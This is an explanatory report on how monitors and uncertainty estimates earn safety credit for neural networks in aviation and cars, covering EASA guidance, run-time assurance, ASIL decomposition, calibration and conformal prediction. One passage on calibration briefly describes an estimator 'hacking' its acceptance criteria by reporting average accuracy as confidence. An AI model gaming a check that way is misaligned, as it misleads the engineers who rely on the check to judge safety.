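Two of the nine steps in EASA's example procedure matter for monitors. In one, the applicant analyses the post-processing, the conventional software that handles the network's outputs, and shows how it changes the failure probabilities. EASA says post-processing usually improves performance or reduces the impact of the model's failures. If a plausibility check removed four in five of the dangerous outputs, their rate would fall from 0.5% to 0.1%. This step is the closest the guidance comes to giving numerical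 credit, although EASA does not mention uncertainty monitors here or suggest a figure for any check.

In the next step, the applicant looks for regions of the ODD where the errors are concentrated and proposes mitigations, such as architectural measures or operating limits. In the example, haze accounts for 0.405 of the 0.5 percentage points, or 81% of the dangerous errors. A monitor that withdrew the guidance in every hazy image would eliminate that 81% and leave the pilot without guidance 5% of the time. If it recognised only nine in ten hazy images, and its misses were unrelated to whether the network was right, it would eliminate 73% of the dangerous errors. The applicant only has to show how well the monitor detects haze and how the network's errors are distributed, not that the monitor can detect whether the network is wrong about a particular image.

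### Checking that errors are uncorrelated

Engineers often duplicate a function in two independent items so that one can back up the other. In MOC-SA-01-9, EASA asks applicants who do this to take particular care that they get the expected improvement, for example by checking that the two items' errors are uncorrelated.

A small correlation can cancel much of the benefit when errors are rare. Suppose two runway finders each fail on a fraction p of images, and the correlation between their failures is ρ. They fail together on a fraction

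p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two components each fail on 1% of images and their failures are uncorrelated, both fail on one image in 10,000. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would look negligible in most statistics, doubles this to about two in 10,000, and a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 11. A test on 10,000 images could reveal the larger correlation but would probably miss the smaller one, because one expected joint failure is hard to distinguish from two.

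Although EASA does not mention monitors in this passage, the same check suits them because a monitor is useful only if it works when the network fails. If the network and monitor share a camera, the applicant would have to count how often the network is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm, then compare that with the rate expected if their failures were independent.

### Monitors as part of explainability

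Many of the EASA objectives that deal directly with monitoring are in the chapters on explainability, which aim to give engineers, authorities, accident investigators and users the information they need about how the system produces its results. The table lists EASA's objectives and how each might apply to the runway finder.

| Objective | What the applicant should provide | Possible application |
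|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output, from measurements or a quantified uncertainty | The runway position with a margin, such as ±4 metres |
| EXP-05 | Monitoring of whether inputs are within the ODD, in range and distribution | A check on visibility, and statistics on the conditions of past landings |
| EXP-06 | Monitoring of whether outputs are within specified performance limits | An alarm if the runway appears to jump 50 metres between images |
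| EXP-07 | Monitoring of whether confidence is at the specified level | An alarm if the margin exceeds ±10 metres |
| EXP-08 | A record of what this monitoring finds | A log entry for each alarm |
| EXP-18 | Training and procedures for handling the monitors' outputs | Practice in continuing an approach without guidance |
| EXP-19 | Timely information about unsafe operating conditions | A warning while the pilot can still abandon the landing |

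EXP-05 contains two tasks, checking that inputs are in range and checking their distribution. A single image can show that visibility is out of range, but checking the distribution takes data from many flights. For example, suppose the applicant assumed that 5% of landings would be at dusk, but an airline makes 40% of its landings then. Every image may still be in range, but the average error rate in the safety assessment no longer applies.

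EASA asks for confidence estimates more firmly in EXP-04 than in the safety assessment. Its safety chapter says that an AI system "may" be able to estimate its uncertainty, but under EXP-04 the applicant should design the system to indicate confidence. An applicant can therefore meet EXP-04 without earning any reduction in assessed risk. Neither EXP-04 nor EXP-07 includes a test of whether the stated confidence is accurate. EASA does call calibration important for surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slower simulations, but it describes a calibrated model as one that "produces calibrated probabilities", which gives an applicant little to test.

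When an applicant reuses an approved network, objectives EXP-04 to EXP-09 apply again, even if only the computer running it changes. (EXP-09 covers recording data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards.) For many data and training objectives, however, the applicant can rely on evidence from the earlier project. This distinction makes sense for an uncertainty monitor, because a different processor can shift the monitor's scores slightly and so change which images trigger an alarm.

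The records also support what EASA calls continuous safety assessment. Before the system enters service, the applicant defines metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods to check that its design assumptions still hold. These resemble the safety performance indicators of UL 4600. EASA suggests updating the original safety analysis with operational data. If the applicant expected an alarm on one approach in 100, and the fleet records four in 100 during its first winter, the applicant has reason to suspect that the images have changed and should recalculate both the network's error rate and the monitor's contribution.

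The pilot's response needs evidence too. EASA warns that as AI systems become more reliable, people will depend on them without fully understanding their limits and be more likely to make mistakes when they fail. A pilot who has landed 300 times with correct guidance may hesitate when the guidance disappears. EASA also recommends concise explanations in time-critical situations. A pilot a few seconds from touchdown would have little use for a full account of why an image is unfamiliar.

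### When a monitor may stand in for missing evidence

EASA's most substantial credit is for safety risk mitigation. EASA recognises that applicants may not be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective on learning assurance and explainability. Under SRM-01, once applicants have defined all the other activities, they determine whether they have covered these objectives well enough or need an "additional dedicated layer of protection". They consider how much is missing, any experience in service, the level of AI, and how critical the constituent is. Under SRM-02, they put any extra protection needed in place.

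EASA's main example is to monitor the constituent's output and, when something is wrong, passivate the system (stop its outputs from having any effect) and recover through a traditional backup. The user may also get a switch to turn the function off, so that wrong outputs don't distract them.

Suppose the developer of the runway finder cannot explain why the network fails on certain kinds of tarmac, and has only a loose bound on its generalisation gap. A conventional program could compare the network's runway position with one derived from satellite navigation and the airport database. If the two differed by more than 15 metres, the program would display the conventional guidance instead of the network's, whether or not anyone could explain the network's error.

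This monitor may let the applicant gain approval with less evidence about the network than the objectives require, but the network's assurance level stays the same. EASA does not specify how much missing evidence monitoring can make up for. It says only that the mitigation should be commensurate with the "residual risk/unknown", so the applicant has to argue each case.

The network's own uncertainty estimate is a weaker candidate for this role than the satellite comparison. EASA says the safety requirements for the mitigation may include independence from the constituent, and the estimate depends on the same training data and internal representation as the output it is supposed to check. EASA does not exclude such estimates, and they could be one input to a monitor that also uses independent information.

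Safety risk mitigation cannot compensate for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or the assessment of ethical issues. It cannot compensate for gaps in the safety assessment because that is where the applicant evaluates the monitor itself. For example, if nobody has analysed what happens when the guidance disappears 30 metres above the ground, a more sensitive monitor will only make it disappear more often.

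The words "additional dedicated layer" also suggest a limit on counting the same monitor twice. If an applicant has already counted the satellite comparison in the failure calculation to bring the rate of dangerous guidance down to the required level, it would be hard to present the comparison as extra protection against any gaps in the learning evidence.

Critics could argue that safety risk mitigation lets an applicant lower assurance by declaring an expensive objective impractical and adding a monitor instead of paying to collect data. EASA's text partly guards against this. The applicant must first define the activities for all the other objectives, and the need for mitigation grows with the constituent's criticality. But "commensurate" is a matter of judgement, and without published decisions, outsiders cannot tell how strictly EASA applies it.

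### The two refusals

EASA will "initially accept only" applications that stay below a set level on all the scales used for aircraft and air traffic systems. Aircraft developers assign level A to functions whose failure could be catastrophic and level D to those whose failure would have minor effects. Air traffic systems use other scales, in which level 1 is the most demanding.

A draft industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, has a similar upper limit. According to slides on its seventh draft (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the first issue is limited to supervised learning with models that do not adapt in operation. The table shows the most demanding level each document allows.

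| | Aircraft (DAL) | Air traffic software (SWAL) | Air traffic systems (AL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA, supervised learning | C | 3 | 4 |
| EASA, unsupervised learning | D | 4 | 5 |
| ED-324/ARP6983, seventh draft | C | 2 | 3 |

EASA is stricter about air traffic than about aircraft. Its list of objectives puts DAL C, SWAL 2 and AL 3 in the same column, but EASA accepts only DAL C of the three. The industry draft standard would cover all three, so a developer of air traffic software could follow it at SWAL 2 and still exceed EASA's limit.

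The regulator's second refusal is that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents". A constituent includes conventional items as well as the learned model, so the monitor's location matters. If the developer of the runway finder puts a conventional monitor inside the constituent, the monitor cannot justify moving the network from level C to level D. The developer also could not build that monitor to level A, because the ceiling applies to every item in the constituent.

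The refusal leaves open what happens at higher levels of the architecture. EASA asks applicants to allocate assurance levels from the system down to each constituent, using the conventional aviation standards with adaptation. It also accepts different levels for different constituents of one system.

### The reasons for refusing

EASA says it set the ceiling because there is little operational experience with its guidance and because it does not yet have means of compliance for some of the challenging objectives at the highest levels. An applicant at level A would therefore not know what evidence was enough. Methods for unsupervised learning are even less mature, and EASA gives generalisation bounds as an example. The only reason EASA gives for the ban on reductions is inexperience with machine learning, and it promises to revisit the limit once people have gained that experience.

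The usual treatment of software suggests a further reason not to relax learning assurance because of a monitor. Engineers do not calculate a failure rate for conventional software, so they rely on rigorous development to keep errors rare. Learning assurance is meant to do the same for a network, but nobody has decades of flight data to show how well it works. Relaxing it would weaken a safeguard of unknown effectiveness and rely instead on a monitor whose detection coverage is also uncertain.

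EASA (2026) is more flexible about AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, it proposes that a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. By this principle, a monitor that catches nine in ten dangerous errors would not exempt a tool from qualification, because one in ten would still get through.

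The refusals also make it harder to get the experience that EASA is waiting for. Thousands of hours with a level D maintenance aid may reveal little about a level B flight function, where errors must be far rarer. Experience at level C would be more informative if operators recorded the monitors' alarms and misses. The refusals seem reasonable as a temporary rule, but EASA has not said how much experience would be enough to lift them.

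### From guidance to rules

EASA took the first formal step towards rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice proposes "detailed specifications" for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The consultation lasted three months, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

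The proposal keeps a limit on criticality, which EASA describes in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* as a deliberate initial limit. The proposal also rules out learning during operation, so developers would train updated models offline and introduce them through a controlled process. This helps anyone seeking credit for a monitor, because a network that kept learning in flight could come to differ from the version the developer tested the monitor on.

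In the same article, EASA says the proposal deals with uncertain outcomes, changes in performance over time, and behaviour on data outside the intended domain. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. These duties closely match the monitoring and recording objectives of Issue 02. EASA also lists safety risk mitigation among the elements of the framework, but does not say in the article whether the ban on reducing assurance levels remains.

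The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems may stop giving answers at the limits of their design domain, or may invent solutions without telling the user. These risks are a reason for the domain monitoring that EASA already expects. The association also wants AI to meet the same certification standards as any other system, and people to remain the only decision-makers. That last demand is stricter than EASA's approach, which at Level 2 lets a system make some decisions under human oversight.

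The proposal could also produce some of the missing experience. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal is meant to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". If operators in those areas record how often their monitors raise alarms and miss errors, EASA will have better grounds for revisiting its limits.

NPA 2025-07 is generic, so EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect it to the existing rules for each part of aviation. That work could be extensive, because EASA's terms of reference list regulations on subjects from pilot licensing to aerodromes, along with all related certification specifications. In September 2026, EASA still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal, and its list of recent work did not include a second one. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the rulemaking in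 a phase that runs until 2027.

In parallel, Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and knowledge), and Level 3, advanced automation. EASA describes it as the final concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap. EASA does not mention the ceiling on assurance levels or the ban on reductions in its announcement, which therefore gives applicants no basis for assuming that either has changed.

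Level 3 changes what a monitor has to achieve. At EASA's Level 3A, a person oversees the system, perhaps remotely, and can step in after an alert. A pilot at Level 1 might look out of the window and notice that the guidance points at a motorway. A remote supervisor of several aircraft may notice nothing until the monitor raises an alarm, so the supervisor is likely to miss any error that the monitor misses. Level 3B has no supervisor, so the aircraft needs an automatic fallback for every alarm.

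## Can an independent monitor lower the assurance demanded of the component it watches?

An independent monitor can lower the assurance demanded of the component it watches if the monitor and its backup can keep the system safe whatever that component does. Engineers have long used this arrangement for complicated software they cannot fully verify. A simple monitor, developed by conventional methods, must meet the strict safety requirement, so the complicated software needs less proof of safety. Uncertainty monitors for neural networks rarely meet the condition, because they miss some errors and usually depend on the same camera and training data as the network.

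Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the arrangement to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed for control systems in 1998. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a simpler, well-verified one takes over when the first is about to cause trouble. The computer scientist Lui Sha later described this as using "simplicity to control complexity". Recent work on learned controllers, such as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), uses the same parts.

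### Run-time assurance

The standards body ASTM turned the idea into a standard practice for aircraft, F3269, first approved in 2017. ASTM lists the 2021 edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, as active, and a free sample includes the binding clauses. The standard calls anything that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance a "complex function", which includes most neural networks. ASTM had drones in mind but says the practice may also suit crewed aircraft and ground systems.

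Four conventionally assured components surround the complex function:

- An input manager checks incoming data for range and consistency before the other components use them.
- A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour, or the complex function's output, with set limits.
- One or more recovery functions provide a safe alternative output.
- A switch passes on exactly one output, from the source that the monitor selects.

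Suppose a learned autopilot flies a survey drone that must stay at least 30 metres above the ground. ASTM calls this limit a predefined bound, and crossing it counts as a failure of the whole arrangement, so the monitor needs a higher trigger threshold. If the drone can descend at 5 metres per second, and the monitor, switch and recovery function together take half a second to react, the drone drops 2.5 metres before the recovery begins. Stopping the descent at 5 m/s² takes another 5² / (2 × 5) = 2.5 metres. If the altimeter can be wrong by 2 metres, the threshold has to be at least 37 metres. ASTM requires the designer to quantify all the delays from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

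This monitor needs only the aircraft's height, which a conventional instrument can measure, regardless of why the autopilot descended. ASTM's example is a ground collision avoidance system of the kind fitted to US Air Force F-16s, in which the pilot is the unassured function. The system takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

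"Coverage" has a different meaning in F3269 from the detection coverage of a pedestrian monitor. It is a region of operating conditions:

D_RTA = D_M ∩ D_RF

D_M contains the conditions in which the designer can assure that at least one monitor detects misbehaviour. D_RF contains the conditions in which at least one recovery function can keep the system safe. If the drone's altimeter is proven only over land and its recovery climb only in winds up to 10 metres per second, together they cover only flight over land in winds up to 10 metres per second. The designer must ensure that the drone uses the arrangement only in those conditions. Where there is a gap, Nagarajan and colleagues write, the designer can either develop another monitor or recovery function or prohibit operation in the uncovered conditions.

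The formula gives no partial credit to a monitor that detects nine errors in ten. The safety monitor "shall" detect behaviour that indicates the system will leave its safe state, and the recovery function "shall" keep the output within the bounds. The designer must also ensure that failures of the monitor and the other assured components are detected and handled.

Other sensible conditions are only recommendations. The designer "should" set the threshold to give an acceptable false alarm rate, prevent rapid switching between the complex and recovery functions, and avoid using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. A developer could therefore meet the binding clauses with a badly trained autopilot, as long as the recovery function always kept the drone above 30 metres. The drone might then spend much of its time recovering and do little surveying.

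### How far an aircraft component's level can fall

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all meet the assurance level that the safety assessment sets for the complex function's job, even if that is level A. The total work may still be less, because a program that compares a height with a threshold is far easier to verify than a learned autopilot.

It is less clear how little assurance the autopilot itself may have. ASTM presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, which suggests that the autopilot may have almost none. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) interprets the existing aviation processes more strictly. With a level A wrapper, the complex function may drop to level C, but only if the developer has not already taken credit at a higher level of the design, for example by using the same backup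 to lower the assurance level of the whole system. The developer also needs assurance that no failure of the learned part can make the monitor fail.

EASA's ceiling for supervised learning in aircraft is also level C. In principle, then, a learned item at level C could serve a level A function inside a conventional level A wrapper. The wrapper would have to be outside the learned constituent, because EASA allows no reduction within a constituent. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* explains that if the monitor and the complex function must have the same level, either the monitor loses its higher level, which defeats the purpose of the pattern, or the developer has to produce more evidence about the complex function.

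### ASIL decomposition

Part 9 of ISO 26262 gives car makers a similar rule, called ASIL decomposition. It splits one safety requirement between two elements, each of which may then have a lower ASIL than the original requirement. ISO charges for Part 9, so the rules below follow safety engineers' common accounts of it.

| Original requirement | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | D + QM, C + A, or B + B |
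| ASIL C | C + QM, or B + A |
| ASIL B | B + QM, or A + A |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

QM stands for quality management, meaning ordinary good development practice without the standard's ASIL-specific measures. Engineers write the original grade in brackets, as in QM(D), so that nobody mistakes the element for one that never had a safety role.

A split is valid only if each element satisfies the original requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. To show independence, the developer analyses dependent failures. These include cascading failures, in which a failure in one element causes the other to fail, and common-cause failures, in which one event disables both. Every plausible cause of such failures needs a countermeasure. Some work, including integrating the two elements, must still be done at the original grade, and the numerical targets for random hardware faults don't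 change.

### A learned detector beside a full-grade monitor

The most attractive split for a learned component is D + QM, which assigns QM to the network and the full grade, D, to the monitor. Whether this works depends on the safety requirement.

Suppose the developer assigns ASIL D to the requirement that the car must not brake hard on a clear road. A pedestrian-detecting network requests braking, and a conventional limiter allows full force if a radar confirms an object ahead and only gentle braking otherwise. If the network reports pedestrians on a clear road, the car slows gently and the requirement still holds. The limiter has its own sensor, processor and power supply, so the developer can make a good case that it is independent of the network. The brakes come after both the network and the limiter and keep their ASIL D requirement.

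Suppose the opposite requirement, that the car must brake for a pedestrian in its path, is also rated ASIL D. The developer assigns QM to the network and ASIL D to an uncertainty monitor that brakes the car when the network's confidence falls below 0.80. This split is valid only if the monitor and its fallback make the car brake for the pedestrian even when the network detects nobody. But when the network classifies the man in the hooded coat as background with 0.98 confidence, the monitor does not trigger braking.

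Developing the monitor to ASIL D does not help here, because the grade determines how carefully the team specifies, codes and tests the comparison with 0.80, and that comparison worked correctly. A monitor that flags 95% of missed pedestrians could greatly reduce residual risk under ISO 21448, but it does not meet the braking requirement by itself, so it cannot take over the ASIL.

Decomposition also covers less than developers may hope. When a working network misses a pedestrian, the miss is a functional insufficiency, which has no ASIL to decompose. Even a valid split would relax only the measures against faults, such as coding mistakes in the software that runs the network, and the developer would still need the same evidence about missed pedestrians.

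### Supervision by functions without AI

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety and AI in all industries. As a technical report it contains no requirements. Its text is freely available in an identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report offers an example of a classification scheme that shows what supervision can achieve. One axis is how the AI is used:

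| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system without automated decisions, for example for diagnostics |
| B1, B2 | Used only during development |
| C | Outside the safety function but with an indirect effect on it |
| D | No effect on the safety function, because of sufficient segregation and control |

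The other axis classifies the technology. Class I can follow existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which developers can identify. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep learning models are likely to belong to Class II or III. The scheme has no solution for Class III at usage levels A to C, but at level D existing safety concepts are enough for every class.

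Separating a network completely from the safety function therefore removes the special demands on it. But a monitor that often has to intervene may not provide complete separation. The report's example for level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, as the survey drone's autopilot does. If the autopilot approaches the ground ten times as often after retraining, the wrapper has ten times as many chances to fail.

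The report describes several forms of supervision, including a detector that switches to a backup without AI when it finds an abnormal input, output or internal state, and a "safety cage" that limits the AI's output to a safe range. If the cage is too tight, the AI behaves like the limiter and adds little. Limits on a moving machine must also account for momentum, since a robot arm that gets a stop command at the edge of its permitted area will swing past it.

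The detector may also use AI, in which case the developer needs to justify its independence from the main system. One of the report's examples is a second, simpler network trained on the outputs of the first to predict how far to trust them. This is a plausible way to build a monitor but a weak basis for arguing independence, because the second network learns partly from the first one's outputs.

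### The successors in 2026

The new ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn this material into requirements. According to BSI, a joint working group of the AI and functional safety committees is writing it. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 will contain requirements for AI within safety functions, AI used to develop safety functions, and safety functions without AI that protect a system using AI. Developers are to use it together with their industry's functional safety standards. This scope includes a conventional monitor around a network, but the public summary gives no conditions for lowering the network's grade.

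The 22440 series was still in preparation during 2026. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a project page at Serbia's standards institute (ISS), gives 11 April as the end of the comment period for a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples. In June, ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety applications, still listed 22440 as a draft. On this evidence, a developer cannot yet claim compliance with a published standard in the series.

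Aviation's ED-324/ARP6983 is also late. EUROCAE opened a consultation on it in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee was by then working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE has since moved the target to 31 December and expects a study of the gaps for reinforcement learning in mid-2027.

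According to the 2025 slides, the seventh draft treats a deployed learned model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. "Correct" means meeting performance thresholds with an accepted level of error. The draft does not change the existing system-level standards, which govern how developers divide assurance levels between a function and its backup. A developer who wants credit for an external monitor would therefore have to make most of the argument under those older standards.

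The wording of the draft's level C ceiling leaves unclear whether a monitored learned item at level C may serve a function with a higher level. The committee says nobody may use the document if the functional hazard assessment leads to an item level above C. However, a functional hazard assessment rates the consequences of losing a function, usually before engineers choose an architecture, while an item level is set after they have divided the work between components. The slides include no worked example of a level A function with a learned item at level C and a conventional monitor.

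### Does an uncertainty monitor fit the pattern?

The drone's height monitor works because height is a physical quantity that a separate instrument can measure. An uncertainty monitor assesses the network's reliability, usually with information from the network itself. Under F3269, a confidence score is an output of the complex function and so counts as unassured data. The input manager can check that the score is between 0 and 1 and arrives on time, but these checks cannot show that a score of 0.98 is justified.

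Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs have a similar problem. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes two kinds. One measures how far operational data have moved from the training data. The other records which patterns of neurons were active during learning and raises an alarm when it detects an unknown pattern. Both define normal by the learning phase, so mistakes from that phase carry over to the monitor.

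A dependent-failure analysis for the pedestrian detector and such a monitor could start with the parts they share:

| Shared part | How one cause defeats both | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Glare hides the pedestrian and leaves what looks like an ordinary bright road | A different kind of sensor |
| Training data | Annotators failed to mark people in hooded coats, so the network learns to ignore them and the monitor finds them familiar | Data that another team collects and labels |
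| Internal features | The network's features omit the detail that distinguishes the coat from a bin bag | A monitor with its own model |
| Processor | A memory fault corrupts both programs | Separate hardware |

Only the last of these problems is routine for safety engineers. They can run the monitor on a second processor to address it, but the monitor will still accept the mislabelled pedestrian.

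*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) lists common causes of failure among the defeaters for monitor architectures. It suggests using a different computer system for the monitor, or accepting some dependence and allowing for it when evaluating confidence. Accepting dependence suits a claim about residual risk, where the developer can estimate how often the network and monitor fail together. It is harder to reconcile with ASIL decomposition, which requires a countermeasure for each plausible shared cause.

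According to the templates, a monitor can also become out of date when sensors degrade, components learn or the environment changes. For example, retraining the network to recognise winter coats changes which neurons respond to them. A monitor that still uses the old activation patterns may raise alarms for people the network now detects correctly, or accept patterns whose meaning has changed.

A developer can make the two networks share fewer of these causes by building the second with a different sensor, team, dataset and labelling rules. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 recommends this kind of diversity and suggests using simulation to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Simulation can reveal a shared weakness, but it cannot rule out weaknesses in scenes that were not simulated. For example, both networks may fail on a pedestrian carrying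 a large mirror, and the simulation would not reveal this if nobody had modelled such a pedestrian.

Using a second network as a more independent monitor also brings back the original assurance problem. In a D + QM split, the second network would have to meet ASIL D, but no accepted method can bring a network to that grade, which is why the developer added a monitor. A third network supervising the second would have the same problem, so the chain needs to end in a component that engineers can assure by conventional means.

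### The case for trusting learned components as little as possible

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, build their approach around the end of that chain. Engineers of critical systems may have to show that failures occur less than once in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish this, so engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment and cannot follow its internal workings in detail.

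They conclude that avoiding faults in the learned component cannot be the main source of assurance, and that the system should instead tolerate those faults. Less complex guards monitor the component while it operates, simpler or different systems monitor the guards, and the last layer uses conventional engineering. This approach, which they call defence in depth, can give strong assurance for the whole system while assuming little about the learned parts. Engineers have used similar methods for commercial software of unknown origin.

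Bloomfield and Rushby place designs on a spectrum by how much assurance credit they take for the learned component, from none at the "dependability" end to full credit at the "trustworthiness" end. Developers justify full credit by careful training, testing and internal safeguards. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer designs near the dependability end, but they acknowledge that guards often need machine learning too, for example to perceive other vehicles, and that practical systems need both approaches.

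A driverless taxi shows how much a conventional last layer of protection can contribute. Suppose one network looks for pedestrians in camera images, and another team's network does the same with lidar. As the last layer, a simple program brakes whenever the lidar detects anything solid in the lane within 10 metres. A longer range would make the taxi brake too often for parked cars on bends and drifting rubbish. If the program takes 0.2 seconds to react and the taxi brakes at 7 m/s², it can stop within 10 metres from any speed up to about 38 km/h. At 50 km/h, it would hit a person standing 10 metres ahead at about 34 km/h.

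The program can meet the braking requirement without either network at speeds up to 38 km/h, for people already standing in the lane more than 10 metres away. Under these conditions, which form a region of coverage in ASTM's sense, the developer could reasonably seek a lower grade for the networks, provided the lidar reliably detects dark clothing and the brakes work as assumed. At higher speeds the taxi needs the networks, so the developer has to take credit for learned components. Operators who can accept a slow vehicle, such as a shuttle on a hospital site, may never need to drive outside the region.

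### When no simple check exists

The opposing case is that a guard for a perception network appears to need the same ability as the network it checks. Developers use a network to detect pedestrians in images because they have no simple, verifiable program that can do it. In control tasks, a guard can compare the machine's state with a known limit, but in perception the task itself is to find out the state of the world.

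For some perception tasks this is too pessimistic, because the guard can do an easier task or use another source of data. The lidar program only has to detect whether something solid is in the lane. The satellite comparison for the runway finder works because a runway does not move and its position is already on record. These checks use information that does not pass through the network's camera or training data, so they can catch errors the network makes with full confidence.

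Other tasks have no such independent check. Lidar can locate a person at the kerb, but telling whether that person is about to step out requires judging posture and gaze. No map shows a police officer's hand signals. A conventional guard can only make the vehicle more cautious, for example by slowing it for everyone near a kerb, which on a busy shopping street would mean driving at walking pace.

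For such tasks, the remaining option is to argue directly that the learned system is safe. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) explores this for aviation's highest assurance level, with arguments built from explicit premises about the system's safety risks. An uncertainty monitor can provide evidence for such an argument, but how much it adds depends on whether its estimates are accurate for the person at the kerb. Developing the monitor to a higher assurance level cannot establish that accuracy.

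## What shows that an uncertainty estimate can be trusted?

An uncertainty estimate can be trusted for safety purposes if errors occur as often as it indicates in every condition that matters, and if an alarm based on it separates wrong outputs from right ones. The established methods mostly address the first requirement, and only on average. They can strengthen a safety case, but none of them shows by itself that a monitor will detect when the component has missed a pedestrian.

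### Calibration

An estimate is calibrated if the stated confidence matches the observed frequency of correct outputs. Formally, for every confidence value p,

P(output is correct | confidence = p) = p

Of all outputs with a confidence of 0.90, nine in ten should be right. Kulaga, in *Introduction to Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, describes a car park that reads number plates by camera and prints a ticket only when the reading is uncertain. An overconfident system accepts misread plates, so drivers have trouble paying, while an underconfident one prints unnecessary tickets.

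The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts N test outputs into bins by confidence, for example from 0.90 to 0.95, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct outputs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The sum runs over all bins b, and n_b is the number of outputs in bin b. Suppose 900 outputs have an average confidence of 0.99 and 98% are correct, while another 100 have an average confidence of 0.60 and 70% are correct. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019. The network is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second. Both errors increase the ECE in the same way, although overconfidence is usually more dangerous.

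The ECE averages over the whole test set, so rare conditions hardly affect it and opposite errors can cancel. For example, if a bin at 0.99 contains equal numbers of daytime predictions, which are always right, and dusk predictions, which are right 98% of the time, the bin shows no error. Kulaga also notes that the shape of a calibration curve depends on the choice of bins, so a developer should fix the bins before the test. If the developer calculates the ECE only from the objects a detector reports, it leaves out any pedestrian the detector missed.

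Perfect calibration alone is weak evidence that a monitor will catch errors. Suppose a network produces 1,000 outputs, all with a confidence of 0.99, and ten are wrong. The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but an alarm that triggers below 0.95 catches none of the ten errors, and raising the threshold above 0.99 would flag all 1,000 outputs. If a second estimate instead assigns 0.90 to 100 of the outputs, including the ten wrong ones, and 1.00 to the other 900, it is also perfectly calibrated, but the alarm at 0.95 catches all ten errors, with 90 false alarms.

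The Brier score takes some account of this difference. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability of an error and what happened (1 for an error, 0 for a correct output), and it splits into three parts:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

Variance depends only on how often the network errs. Resolution measures how well the estimate separates cases with high and low error rates, and unreliability measures how poorly the estimate is calibrated. Lower scores are better. In the example, the first estimate scores 0.0099 and the second scores 0.0090, which is only 9% better, even though the share of errors caught rises from zero to 100%. A developer who wants credit therefore has to measure detection coverage directly, at the threshold the car will use.

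*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022) recommends checking whether an estimator could meet all its acceptance criteria without fulfilling the purpose of the underlying requirements, which it compares to "hacking" a reward. A limit on expected calibration error (ECE) alone would be easy to hack, since an estimator could report the network's average accuracy as its confidence in every prediction.

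### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. According to the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), it works with any trained model and needs no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. A common version has four steps.

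1. The developer sets aside n labelled examples that the network has not trained on.
2. For each example, the developer calculates how badly the network's output fits the correct answer. The score could be one minus the probability that the network gave to the correct class.
3. The developer chooses a permitted failure rate δ, multiplies n + 1 by 1 − δ, rounds up to get a rank k, and takes the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
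4. For a new input, the set includes every class whose score does not exceed the threshold.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the correct answer) ≥ 1 − δ

With 999 examples and δ = 0.01, k is 990. If the 990th smallest score is 0.97, the set includes every class to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.03. For a blurred figure with 0.60 for background and 0.40 for a person, the set contains both classes, and the car can slow down. The network classified the man in the hooded coat as background with 0.98 confidence, so his set contains only "background". That set is wrong, but it can be among the 1% of sets that the guarantee allows to be wrong.

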